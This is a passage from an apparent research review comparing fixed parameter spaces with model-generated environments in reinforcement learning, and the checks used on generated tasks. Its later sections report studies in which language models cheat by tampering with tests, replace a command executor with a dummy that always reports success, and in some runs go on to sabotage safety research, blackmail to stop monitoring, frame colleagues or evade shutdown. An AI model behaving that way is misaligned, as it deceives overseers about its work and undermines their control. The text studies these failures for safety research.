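Other systems let the generator write less than DiCode does, and some of them work well. Eurekaverse's programs, for instance, define only terrain and goal points. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o write an initial set of parkour courses and trained eight policies in parallel, each on its own share. They then tested each policy on all the courses, kept the best one, and had GPT-4o revise the courses that policy had trained on. They repeated this for five rounds.

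The test courses covered 20 obstacle types, including stepping stones, staircases and a balance beam, each at ten levels of difficulty. The language model never saw these courses. On average, Eurekaverse's policy reached nearly two more goal points than a policy trained on courses that human experts had designed for this kind of robot, and it came close to a policy trained directly on the test courses. Training on random arrangements of ramps and boxes produced no measurable improvement. Liang and colleagues also report that Eurekaverse's policy worked on a real four-legged robot and did better there than the policy trained on human-designed courses.

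Liang and colleagues ran three repetitions. Part of the gain may come from the number of courses. The human-designed policy learned faster at first and then levelled off, which they attribute to its relatively few distinct courses. A person willing to design hundreds of courses might match the language model, but few would bother when a run of Eurekaverse took about $15 in language model fees and a day on eight graphics processors. The result is encouraging for designers who want to keep control, because Eurekaverse got a large benefit from generated code without using that code to define the reward.

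Where a designer does want the generator to invent goals, the reward machines in ATLAS offer a restricted way to do it. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues define a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, P, δ, R, u₀, u_A⟩. U is a set of states, P the vocabulary of events that the machine can respond to, and δ the rule for moving between states. R gives the reward for each move, u₀ is the starting state, and u_A is the state that counts as finishing. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine works like this:

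| What happens | State before | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent faces a red square | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| The agent faces a ball | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| The agent faces a red square | u₁ | u_A | 1 |

The first visit to the red square earns no reward because the machine requires a ball first. DiCode's goals can't express this order, since they only check that the agent has completed every achievement on the list.

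ATLAS's vocabulary is small enough to inspect. It has 49 ways to describe an object, counting colours and whether a door is open, closed or locked. With three relations, this gives at most about 2,500 possible events. A five-step task can combine them in about 10¹⁷ ways, but each step is one of those 2,500 events. In the main experiments, every task gave 1 point for finishing and no other reward, so the generator couldn't make one task worth more than another.

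ATLAS's generator changes tasks by swapping an event or adding or removing a step. If the agent completes only the first half of a task, the generator can also make that half a separate task or start a new task where the agent stopped. Most random pairs of tasks and worlds are impossible, and an agent trained on random pairs learned to solve almost none. The curriculum methods did far better. One of them started with single rooms, one object and one-step tasks, and its scores were similar to those of the versions that started from varied random tasks.

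*Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (Ray, 2026) is at the narrowest end, varying only two or three numbers in each environment. On a racing track, road curvature ranges from 0.31 to 0.71 and obstacle probability from 0.05 to 0.13. A version of the two-legged walker's course has ranges for friction, pit frequency and slope. The reward formula never changes. The car always earns points for covering the track and loses 50 for each obstacle it hits.

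Training starts with the easiest settings, and an algorithm gradually raises the upper limit of each range. If it calculates that a higher limit would lower the agent's estimate of its future reward, it raises the limit. Otherwise it leaves the limit unchanged.

Ray reports the best average reward of any method in both environments, but the margins are small. On the racing track, it averaged 650, compared with 617 for a simple schedule that raised the limits at a steady pace, with standard deviations of 134 and 166. The simple schedule also hit fewer obstacles. For the walker, the averages were 127 and 117, with standard deviations around 140. With so few numbers to vary, a sophisticated generator may have little room to improve on a steady increase in difficulty. A space this small is easy to control, but it probably doesn't allow gains like those Eurekaverse and DiCode found.

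### What a fixed engine guarantees

Mitsides and colleagues use a game engine because it always follows its own rules, while a learned world model can produce events that make no sense. They list the engine's limits as a drawback, since a model can configure Craftax's world but can't invent new mechanics. They don't present the engine as a safety measure, so any safety benefit is a side effect.

One benefit is that designers need to verify the success check only once. OMNI-EPIC wrote a new check for each task, and two of the published checks passed or failed the robot for the wrong reasons. In every Craftax level, the same code determines whether the player has defeated a gnome warrior, and in ATLAS a single function recognizes all the events. A mistake in that code would affect many tasks, but a person could find it by testing one function instead of hundreds.

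DiCode's levels are also few enough to read. A run has 75 rounds of generation with about seven working levels each, which makes a little over 500 levels. Mitsides and colleagues have published the archives of five runs, with each level's description, code, results and the model's stated reasoning. The interface makes these programs easier to review, because a reader who knows the 12 settings can quickly see which rules a level has changed. A run that generated a million levels would be too large to review this way.

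A fixed reward formula gives the designer less control over incentives than it seems to, because changing the rules changes which behaviour earns the reward. The researchers' own starting level for combat is an example. A zombie takes 2 of the player's 9 points of health with each hit and can hit about every five steps. The player recovers about one point every 25 steps in the real game, but five times faster in the combat level, which restores roughly half of what each hit takes. Craftax's own reward for defeating a zombie is 1 point in both, and the combat level adds a bonus because defeating one is its goal. Standing still and trading blows is a much better way to earn that reward in the combat level than in the real game. A generated level could set the monsters' damage to zero, and the agent could then learn that monsters are harmless.

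DiCode limits this problem by drawing a fifth of every batch from the real game, where monsters do full damage. Mitsides and colleagues also evaluate the agent only on the real game. Both measures need a target chosen in advance, which a system that keeps inventing tasks forever, as Wang and colleagues wanted, would not have. Without a target, altered rules could change the agent's habits in any way, and no fixed test would show how much they had changed.

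How much a fixed engine rules out depends on what it contains and what its interface exposes. Craftax contains monsters, tools and terrain, so no level can teach an agent to send a fraudulent email. OMNI-EPIC also used a fixed engine, PyBullet, but its programs could compute anything around the engine and reward the result, so fixing the physics ruled out very little. An engine that included a web browser or a command line, as some environments for language-model agents do, would rule out even less.

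DiCode's guarantees may also be temporary. Mitsides and colleagues write that the model "cannot yet invent entirely new physical laws or mechanics", and the obvious next step is to let it write some of the game's rules as well as set numbers in them. A generated program could then make "defeat a gnome warrior" register when the player drinks water. The 67 achievements would keep their names, but the designer could no longer tell from the names what the agent was learning to do.

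## What fixed parameter spaces actually bounded

POET's caps on its parameters and DiCode's fixed list of achievements both rule out tasks before training starts. According to the argument from lost bounds, a designer who lets a model write whole programs gives up this kind of safety measure. How much that matters depends on what the measure covered. A fixed parameter space limited the tasks that a generator could propose, though less thoroughly than it seems, and it never limited the behaviour that an agent learned from them. It also helped to protect anything outside the simulator from the effects of training, but so did other parts of these systems that a designer can easily overlook.

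### What a parameter list guarantees about tasks

A bound by construction is a claim that every parameter setting θ in Θ produces a task with some property P. A designer can easily establish this claim when no parameter affects P, as with POET's reward, or when P limits a single parameter, as with POET's cap on gap width.

Properties that depend on several parameters together are much harder to guarantee, because a parameter list usually caps each one separately. A walker may be able to cross a wide gap, climb a tall stump and cope with rough ground, yet have no chance on a course with all three at their maximum. POET's caps allow that course, and only the score filter, which runs after generation, keeps it out of training.

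Even with only one parameter, a permitted setting can produce a hopeless task. Jiang and colleagues tested agents on racing tracks with patches of invisible ice, where the car can neither speed up nor brake. A single number, q, sets the chance of ice on each stretch of track. At q = 0.8, agents from all four training methods they compared scored below zero on average. The agents had trained on far less ice, so better-prepared ones might have done somewhat better.

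A bounded space can also contain harmful combinations of settings, even when each range looks safe and the designer wrote the whole reward. Suppose a simulator trains a warehouse robot, and the generator can set only two numbers: how many people are standing in the aisle, from 0 to 5, and how much time the robot has, from 10 to 60 seconds. The robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel in time and loses 1 point for each person it bumps into. Waiting for people to clear the aisle takes 15 seconds. With 60 seconds, the robot does best by waiting, which earns 10 points. With 10 seconds and five people, waiting earns nothing and pushing through earns 5 points, so training rewards the robot for pushing people aside.

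The parameter list still helps the designer here, because raising the penalty above 10 points makes pushing unprofitable at every setting, and the fix lasts as long as the generator runs. If the generator wrote the reward for each task, it could bring back the old penalty in the next one.

### Agents that found another way to score

A parameter list restricts Θ, the set of possible environments, but not Π, the set of policies an agent could follow, which contains everything its neural network can do with its controls. Training favours whichever policies score highest, and if the reward has a loophole, these may be policies that nobody wanted, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

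*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Many of them involve reward hacking. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve walking creatures and scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking. Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping creatures and scored each one by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

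Other agents exploited bugs in the simulator. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to slow down aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The best programs applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. An agent playing the arcade game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that made the game award points endlessly, raising the best score by such agents from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's developers hadn't known about the bug.

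People had built all of these worlds by hand, without a generator. The expressible set contained only one task, yet the agents still behaved in ways nobody had foreseen.

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment comes closer to generated environments, because the simulator varied the rooms and objects from game to game within ranges the researchers had set. Some seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

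The 2018 collection doesn't show how often such exploits happen, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best of 90 submissions. The exploits above did no damage. Typically, a researcher noticed a suspicious score, watched the agent and repaired the score or the simulator. A walker with four motors can't do much worse than walk strangely because its controls are so limited, but an agent that can write programs doesn't have that protection.

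### What carried over from hand-built coding environments

Language models act by writing text and code, so they have many more ways to exploit an environment than earlier agents did. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes how earlier agents mostly found exploits by accident while trying different actions, whereas recent models often reason about how the evaluation works and then deliberately pursue a high score.

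The environment in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) has tasks about as narrow as POET's. In each problem, the model has to combine a few numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit two files, one with the problem and a space for the answer, the other with the test that checks the answer. Training rewards the model if the test passes. The researchers separately calculate whether the answer is correct, but don't use this in training. A model cheats if it passes the test with a wrong answer.

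Two of the eight models trained in this environment learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the models that hadn't cheated preliminary training on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, so the training data included about 190 solutions that cheated. After this, the same reinforcement learning led several of the models to cheat. In the final evaluation, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96% of problems, always by tampering with the test. Llama 3.1 8B had the same preliminary training and hardly cheated.

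Every model faced the same kind of problem, and a person could describe all the problems the encoding could express in one sentence. The models behaved differently because of their earlier training and their design, which the encoding does not influence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this by comparing two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, the one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more.

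Learning to cheat in a hand-built environment is a bigger concern if it changes how a model behaves elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues report that cheating learned on arithmetic problems spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments later sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious people. Other researchers have since looked for the same effect in models that anyone can download, with mixed results.

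Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and with a prompt that described ways to cheat. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour into one score. Eight came from an automated auditor that held long conversations with the model. The other two came from staged scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

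Misbehaviour rose when a model began to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of the environment with the loopholes closed, and these models scored lower for misbehaviour. In another version, the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its misbehaviour score was close to that of models that had never learned to. The tasks and loopholes were unchanged, so a few words in the prompt largely determined whether learning to cheat raised misbehaviour.

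They also tried to set a limit on behaviour before training. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws, hoping it would learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways. When questioned, the model endorsed this view, so the limit seemed to work. After reinforcement learning, though, the limit had failed. The model's four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs of cheating models that hadn't seen the documents. The study covers one model and one environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

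Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models on programming contest problems they had made exploitable. The models learned about the exploits either from synthetic documents or from a prompt that asked them not to use the exploits. The table shows some of the runs in which models learned to cheat.

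| Model and run | Source of the exploits | Misbehaviour, average of six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

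The two Olmo 7B runs with documents differ only in random seed, but one framed a colleague far more often than the other. This scenario accounted for most of the rise in the average for the Olmo models. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models the same way with the exploits disabled. Olmo 32B clearly misbehaved more than its control, but the result for Olmo 7B is less certain because its control also drifted towards misbehaviour.

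Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wide variety of exploitable programming environments without telling the models about any exploits. Both models learned to cheat, but the researchers saw almost no broad effect. In one environment, they had protected the tests so well that they thought the model would need real ingenuity to get around them. GPT-OSS replaced the program that executed its commands with a dummy that always reported success.

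The trained models also tried to cheat much more often in several environments they had never seen, but failed to find exploits in others that the researchers had expected to be easy. Scores stayed near zero on the same six tests of misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. Yudelson and Ivanov told a model during training that cheating was evil, hoping that disobeying would make its behaviour worse in general. The model kept cheating but didn't otherwise change. They think their models learned a set of tricks instead of a general disposition, though they say they may not have trained the models for long enough.

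*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports mixed results. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main test of misbehaviour, but one of them, a version of o3-mini, became more likely to sabotage oversight. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned models on examples of harmless cheating instead of using reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.1 went on to fantasize about dictatorship and evade shutdown. They say the result needs to be confirmed with more realistic tasks and training methods.

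Cheating spreads fairly reliably to similar tasks, while broader misbehaviour depends on the model, the prompt and the text the model was given beforehand. Published results may exaggerate the broader effect. A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post claimed that several earlier attempts to produce it through reinforcement learning had failed and were never published.

These studies show that a model can learn to exploit a hand-built environment. None of them compares hand-built environments with generated ones, so they don't show that the two are equally risky. The versions with closed loopholes also show that removing the flaws prevents the problem. A person is more likely to get one environment right than a model is to get ten thousand right, so having few tasks may well help in practice. But that advantage comes from careful checking, and a parameter list is only one way to make checking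 easier.

### Distortion inside the permitted set

An agent can learn the wrong thing even when every task is legitimate and the reward has no loophole. This happens when the generator changes how common something is and the agent can't see it. The icy road is the standard example, and Jiang and colleagues worked out when the problem arises. They write τ for everything the agent has observed and done so far. The agent's best guess about the environment then follows Bayes' rule:

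P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) · P(τ | θ)

The last factor depends on how the environment works, so the generator can't alter it. The generator does control P(θ), which is how common each setting is in training. Changing P(θ) makes no difference if the agent's observations already identify θ. But when several settings fit the observations, the agent has to rely on how common each one was in training, so a generator that distorts these frequencies distorts the agent's decisions.

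In one experiment, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct on that level. A correct apple earns 3 points, a correct banana earns 10, and the apple is correct on 70% of levels in the real distribution. Always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent should choose the banana. If the generator makes the apple correct on 80% of training levels, the apple earns 2.4 on average and the banana 2, so the agent learns to choose the apple. In the real distribution, that choice earns 2.1 instead of 3.

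Jiang and colleagues' generator behaved similarly but less stably. It searches for high-regret levels, so it kept changing which fruit was usually right, and its agents performed worse than those trained by any other method. Agents trained on random levels did a little better but struggled to get through the rooms. The best results came from letting the generator choose the rooms but drawing the correct fruit at its true frequency.

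For the racing tracks, Jiang and colleagues assumed that ice covers about 6% of a typical track. They compared random training tracks, an ordinary curriculum, a curriculum that always drew the ice at its realistic rate, and their own method, SAMPLR. The table gives average scores on Formula 1 tracks over ten runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random tracks | Ordinary curriculum | Curriculum with realistic ice | SAMPLR |
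|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic rate | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

The ordinary curriculum came last in every row. It also showed the car too little ice, whereas the generator in the icy-road story proposes too much. Jiang and colleagues think this is because cars score higher on dry tracks, and regret tends to be larger where scores are larger. So even in a simple space that the designer fully understood, it was hard to predict which way the generator would skew training.

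SAMPLR lets the generator pick icy tracks but corrects what the car learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed and redraws the hidden ice according to how common ice really is, given what the car has experienced so far. The car learns from what would have happened on that version of the track, so it gets practice in rare conditions without learning to treat them as normal.

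To make the correction, researchers need a simulator they can reset to any state, and they need to know how often the hidden conditions occur in reality. The correction is easier with a parameter list, because the designer can mark each parameter that the agent can't observe, whereas any line of a generated program can introduce a new hidden condition. If a system invents its own goals and worlds indefinitely, there may be no true frequency to correct towards.

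### What training can reach outside the simulator

The simulator treats a POET course as data. It reads the gap width and uses the number only to draw a gap. A strange value can normally do nothing worse than crash the program that reads it. In a 1997 five-in-a-row tournament at the University of Texas, a student's program crashed its opponents this way. It had evolved to open with a move extremely far away on the unlimited board. The move was only a pair of coordinates, but the other programs ran out of memory trying to enlarge their boards to include it, and they forfeited. Treating input as data therefore protects against crashes only if the program reading it can handle every value it might receive, which a designer can usually ensure by capping the values.

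Generated code is riskier because the computer executes it, and a program can do whatever its permissions allow. Lehman and colleagues describe a small example from long before language models could write programs. In an experiment on evolving software, the score measured how closely a program's output matched some target files. One program deleted those files when it ran, and with nothing left to compare, the scoring function gave every program a perfect score.

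The public repository for the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, warns that the system runs untrusted code written by a model. Its developers consider openly malicious actions highly unlikely with the models they use, but they say the code "may still behave destructively due to limitations in model capability or alignment". Users run the system with Docker, which isolates programs from the rest of the machine, and accept the remaining risk. The Darwin Gödel Machine generates agents, not environments, but the same risk applies to any system that runs generated environments, including OMNI-EPIC. For example, a program meant to build a bridge can overwrite a file by mistake.

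A fixed parameter list removes the risk from running the environment's code, but not the risk from any code the agent runs. The table shows which programs could affect the machine in each combination of environment and agent.

| | Agent uses a few fixed controls | Agent writes and runs programs |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks described by numbers** | Neither (POET) | The agent's programs (*Countdown-Code*) |
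| **Tasks written as code** | The environment's programs (OMNI-EPIC) | Both (a model that writes coding tasks for a coding agent) |

POET's agents could not reach outside systems because its walkers could only move their legs and its courses were defined only by numbers. The limits on the agent's controls matter at least as much as the numeric encoding, though supporters of narrow encodings tend to credit the encoding. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached other organizations' real systems from human-built environments.

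Training can also affect the world later, when someone uses the trained agent. Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks from open-ended search to come from agents that work in simulation but fail unexpectedly in reality. In a simple example of this kind of failure, Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit on a real chip to tell two signals apart, and it worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of his laboratory. Limiting the training tasks does not protect against such failures, and a narrow set of tasks may make them more likely because the agent has met fewer situations.

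### How much of the bound was real

On this evidence, fixed parameter spaces limited what a task could contain and the reward formula, but not the agent's behaviour. A designer who moves to unrestricted programs loses those limits. Narrow encodings also reduced the risk to other systems, but mainly in combination with simple controls, so a developer who gives a coding agent hand-built tasks has already given up much of that protection.

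The behaviour estimate is the most likely to change, because researchers haven't tested it directly. A good experiment would train copies of the same agent for the same number of steps on tasks from a parameter list, tasks from code that can't touch the reward, or tasks from code that writes everything, including the reward. Researchers would then count the exploits in each group and run the same misbehaviour tests on all the agents. If agents trained on the parameter list exploited their environments much less, or if their exploits carried over less to other tasks, then narrow encodings did limit behaviour to some extent, though without guaranteeing it.

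Ecoffet and colleagues suggested an easier way to test for failures outside simulation, by changing some physical constants in POET's simulator, or rebuilding its courses in a more realistic physics engine, and seeing how the walkers perform. If walkers from the five-parameter courses failed less often or less severely than walkers from more varied terrain, that would count in favour of the narrow encoding. The most useful evidence on the risk to other systems would be a record of how often generated environment code has done something destructive while running under ordinary isolation. If that almost never happens, encoding environments as a list of numbers did provide protection, but ordinary isolation could easily replace it.

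## Whether checks on generated code can replace a built-in bound

A designer who lets a language model write whole environments has no parameters to cap, so any limit on the tasks has to come from checks after generation. Developers can test whether the code runs, whether an agent can complete the task and whether the reward matches the description. They can also screen the content and have a person or a model read the program. These checks remove many bad tasks, but each misses some problems, including some that other checks also miss.

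### Does the code run?

The easiest way to test generated code is to run it, and both OMNI-EPIC and DiCode do this. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, relied on the same test to build 1,000 practice environments for agents that use software tools. Their system, Agent World Model, starts from a short description, such as an online shop. GPT-5 proposes ten tasks, then writes a database, sample records, the tools the agent uses to read and change the database, and a check for each task. When a component crashes, the system sends the model the error message and asks for a correction, up to five times. More than 85% of the components worked at the first attempt.

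Two other models then inspected 100 of the finished environments. GPT-5.1 reported bugs in 74 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83. By their respective estimates, bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible. Many of the bugs were minor, such as code that mishandled an unusual input, and only about 4% of training attempts hit an environment error. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the environments instead of GPT-5, the share of programs that ran rose from 87% to 99%, but the share with bugs also rose, from 83% to 89%. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that an environment matches its description.

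### Can the task be solved?

To find out whether a task is possible, developers usually let a capable agent attempt it. Success normally shows that it is, but failure could mean that the task is impossible or just that it is hard. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that GPT-5 passed fewer than a fifth of the tests on 3.07% of a set of generated programming problems, and treats this as a sign that those problems may be flawed. R1, a weaker model, fell below the same threshold on 13.12%. The estimate of how many problems are flawed therefore depends on the solver, and a developer who discards every task the solver fails also discards the hardest good tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concedes that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible, but still uses it as a practical filter.

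More careful checking can help a good deal. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), researchers verified and repaired generated web environments before training, then audited 120 environments and 720 tasks with methods that the repair process hadn't used. The share of tasks wrongly marked as feasible fell from 12.4% to 2.3%.

In DiCode, an impossible level only wastes computing time. An impossible task can do more harm when the agent writes programs, because cheating may be the only way to score. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), environments that allow cheating, or that nobody can solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour in its models. A solvability test can't separate these tasks from sound ones, because it relies on each task's own success check, and an agent that cheats past that check makes the task look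 solvable.

### Does the reward match the description?

A generated check can accept bad solutions or reject good ones. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *VerifierBench*. They gave 19 language models the instructions and environments for 222 tasks and asked each model to write programs that decide whether a solution is correct. They ran the programs on 4,993 solutions, including valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the check. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of the correct solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong ones. The model with the best overall score, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% and rejected 94.6%.

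These rates are worse for training than they sound, because most attempts at a hard task are wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and gets 100 right. At Astra's rates, the check would pass 67 of the 100 correct attempts and as many as 49 of the 900 wrong ones, so up to 42% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong. (An agent's real mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones that Yin and colleagues constructed.)

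Most of the wrongly rejected solutions came from checks that rejected everything. A solvability test would remove those checks, since no agent could ever pass them, but it would not remove checks that are too lenient.

A model can test its own check and still miss the problem, as happened in one of the failures. For a bank's customer service task, Astra wrote a list of the tools a solution was allowed to use, but left out a harmless lookup that the task permitted. Its sample solution for testing the check left out the same lookup, so the test couldn't reveal the omission, and the finished check rejected all nine correct solutions. Setting Astra to reason for longer hardly changed its overall score.

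The same thing can happen on a larger scale when one model writes the task, the reward and the success check, as in OMNI-EPIC. Shared mistakes may be one reason its checks matched human judgement only 72.7% of the time.

#### Keeping the two accounts apart

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tried to limit shared errors in programming tasks by withholding the tests from one agent, which writes a formal specification from the description and the existing code. Another agent translates the tests into the same formal language. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then determines whether any program could satisfy both the specification and the tests. If none could, the task contradicts itself, and anyone can recheck the proof without trusting the models.

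Biyani and Dvijotham tested the system on tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the description. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system proved a conflict in 51.1% of them and wrongly declared 8.1% free of conflict. A model that only examined the task and gave an opinion missed 39.8%.

SpecGuard's proof covers only the translations, so it is only as reliable as they are. A manual audit found 52 of 60 proofs faithful to the original task. The same model performs every role, so a phrase it always misreads would be wrong in both translations. SpecGuard is limited to tasks where correctness depends on the output for a given input, which excludes most of what happens when a robot crosses a bridge.

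### What the audits found

Other researchers have audited checks by trying to earn the reward without doing the task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models for patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, then ran each patch alongside the real fix to see whether they behaved differently. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on command-line tasks. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official checks of existing benchmarks, which gives a baseline for judging generated ones.

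| Tasks or solutions | Audit | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks | Zeng and colleagues | A model managed to cheat on 22% |
| 49 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified | Rajan | 22.4% accepted a patch that differed in behaviour from the real fix; 57.8% with a stronger attacker |
| 873 passing solutions to tasks with artificially inserted bugs | Rajan | 6.9% were wrong fixes |
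| 106 programming tasks with hand-written checks | *Veritas* | 36 gave full marks to a fix with one piece missing |
| 82 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam | *Veritas* | 27 accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one |

The hand-written checks did badly too, so generated checks don't have to be perfect to compete with them.

The row on inserted bugs is the most relevant to generated training tasks. Software created those bugs, a model wrote the bug reports, and developers had already trained an open coding agent on the solutions because they passed the tests. The 873 solutions exclude any identical to the reference fix, and models, not people, judged which were wrong. On a second public training set, the rate was 5.4%.

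Rajan's first result depends heavily on the attacker. With the same tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got past more than twice as many as Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the patches may have been legitimate alternatives. Counting only differences on cases described in the bug report lowers the figures to 8.2% and 21.8%, still a large increase. The Beam model's developers removed every task that a cheating agent had exploited, but that excludes only the exploits this agent could find. An agent in training keeps improving, so its developers have to repeat the search for exploits, whereas POET's cap on gap width worked equally well against every walker.

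Repairing weak checks partly works. Zeng and colleagues had one model repeatedly attack and repair each check, while confirming that honest solutions still passed. Of 295 tasks that Claude Opus 5 had exploited, 201 (68.1%) withstood three further attempts. But when Opus 5 could read the check's code, it still succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts, down from 99.3%.

Rajan found that repairs to exploitable tasks also need testing. Of the new tests that a model wrote to block exploits, 61.9% rejected the correct fix. In one experiment, a model acting as judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

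### Training the judge along with the agent

Some systems change the tasks and the reward while the agent learns. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, use a language model, called the reward model, to rate every step that the agent takes as +1 or −1. The reward for a step is

R = O + (λ/m) Σ Sⱼ

O is +1 if the attempt passes the task's success check and −1 if it doesn't. S₁ to Sₘ are m separate ratings of the same step, and λ sets how much they count. With the usual setting of λ = 1 and three ratings, a step in a successful attempt that gets two approvals and one disapproval scores 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33. In a failed attempt, three approvals bring the score only to 0. The ratings can therefore never make a step in a failed attempt score higher than a step in a successful one.

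The reward model learns from the same number, R. Its reward for giving a step the rating S is R × S, so it is rewarded for approving steps when R is positive. If an agent finds a way to fool the success check, the reward model will learn to approve the steps that fooled the check. Another model then rewrites the tasks using the reward model's comments, so one fault in the success check could spread to every part of the system. This follows from the formulas, but Wang, Xie and colleagues' experiments don't show it happening.

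The system rewrites a task when the agent succeeds on more than 80% or fewer than 20% of its attempts. It keeps a harder version only if the agent's success rate drops but stays above 20%, and an easier version only if the rate rises but stays below 80%. For example, if the agent completes a task in seven of eight attempts, the system will keep a harder version that it completes in four, but not one that it completes in one. In a test of this filter, a much stronger model tried each new task 16 times and solved between 94% and 97% of the tasks at least once. The filter would also accept a task on which the agent succeeds half the time by cheating, because the task would appear to have the ideal difficulty.

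When everything adapted together, success on familiar kinds of computer tasks rose from 40.4% to 52.1%, compared with 48.3% when only the agent learned. Success in a text-based game rose from 39.0% to 60.2%. Training on the reward model's ratings alone did better than training on the success check alone. Wang, Xie and colleagues see this as a way to train agents without human-written checks.

However, the reward model had learned from those checks. For computer tasks, the rewriting model could add or remove hints, but a new goal needed a new check, so the researchers prepared variations of 47 tasks, with their checks, before training. The system's success on computer tasks is partly evidence for fixing the checks in advance.

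### Is the content acceptable?

A task can pass every test described so far and still teach something the designer would object to. For example, a simulated call centre might give the agent a point for every confused customer it talks into buying insurance they don't need. The code runs, the agent can succeed and the reward matches the description. The designer therefore also needs a screen, probably another model, that reads each task and rejects the objectionable ones.

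Suppose a generator writes 30,000 tasks, 1% of them are unacceptable, and the screen catches 95% of those. The screen rejects 285 of the 300 unacceptable tasks and lets 15 into training. If it also wrongly rejects 2% of the acceptable tasks, the designer loses 594 good ones.

A second screen with a 95% catch rate would miss fewer than one of the remaining 15 on average, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first screen's. Two similar models will probably miss similar tasks. If the second caught only half of what the first missed, seven or eight would still get through.

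The designer could also read a random sample of the accepted tasks. If a fraction p of them are unacceptable, the chance of finding none in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. A designer who reads 3,000 tasks and finds nothing wrong can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. (A quick rule is to divide 3 by the sample size.)

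That is reassuring, but a rate of 0.1% could still mean 30 unacceptable tasks among 30,000. In the example with 15 unacceptable tasks left, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about one time in five. The calculation also assumes the reader recognizes every unacceptable task. A reader who notices half of them can only put the rate below 0.2%.

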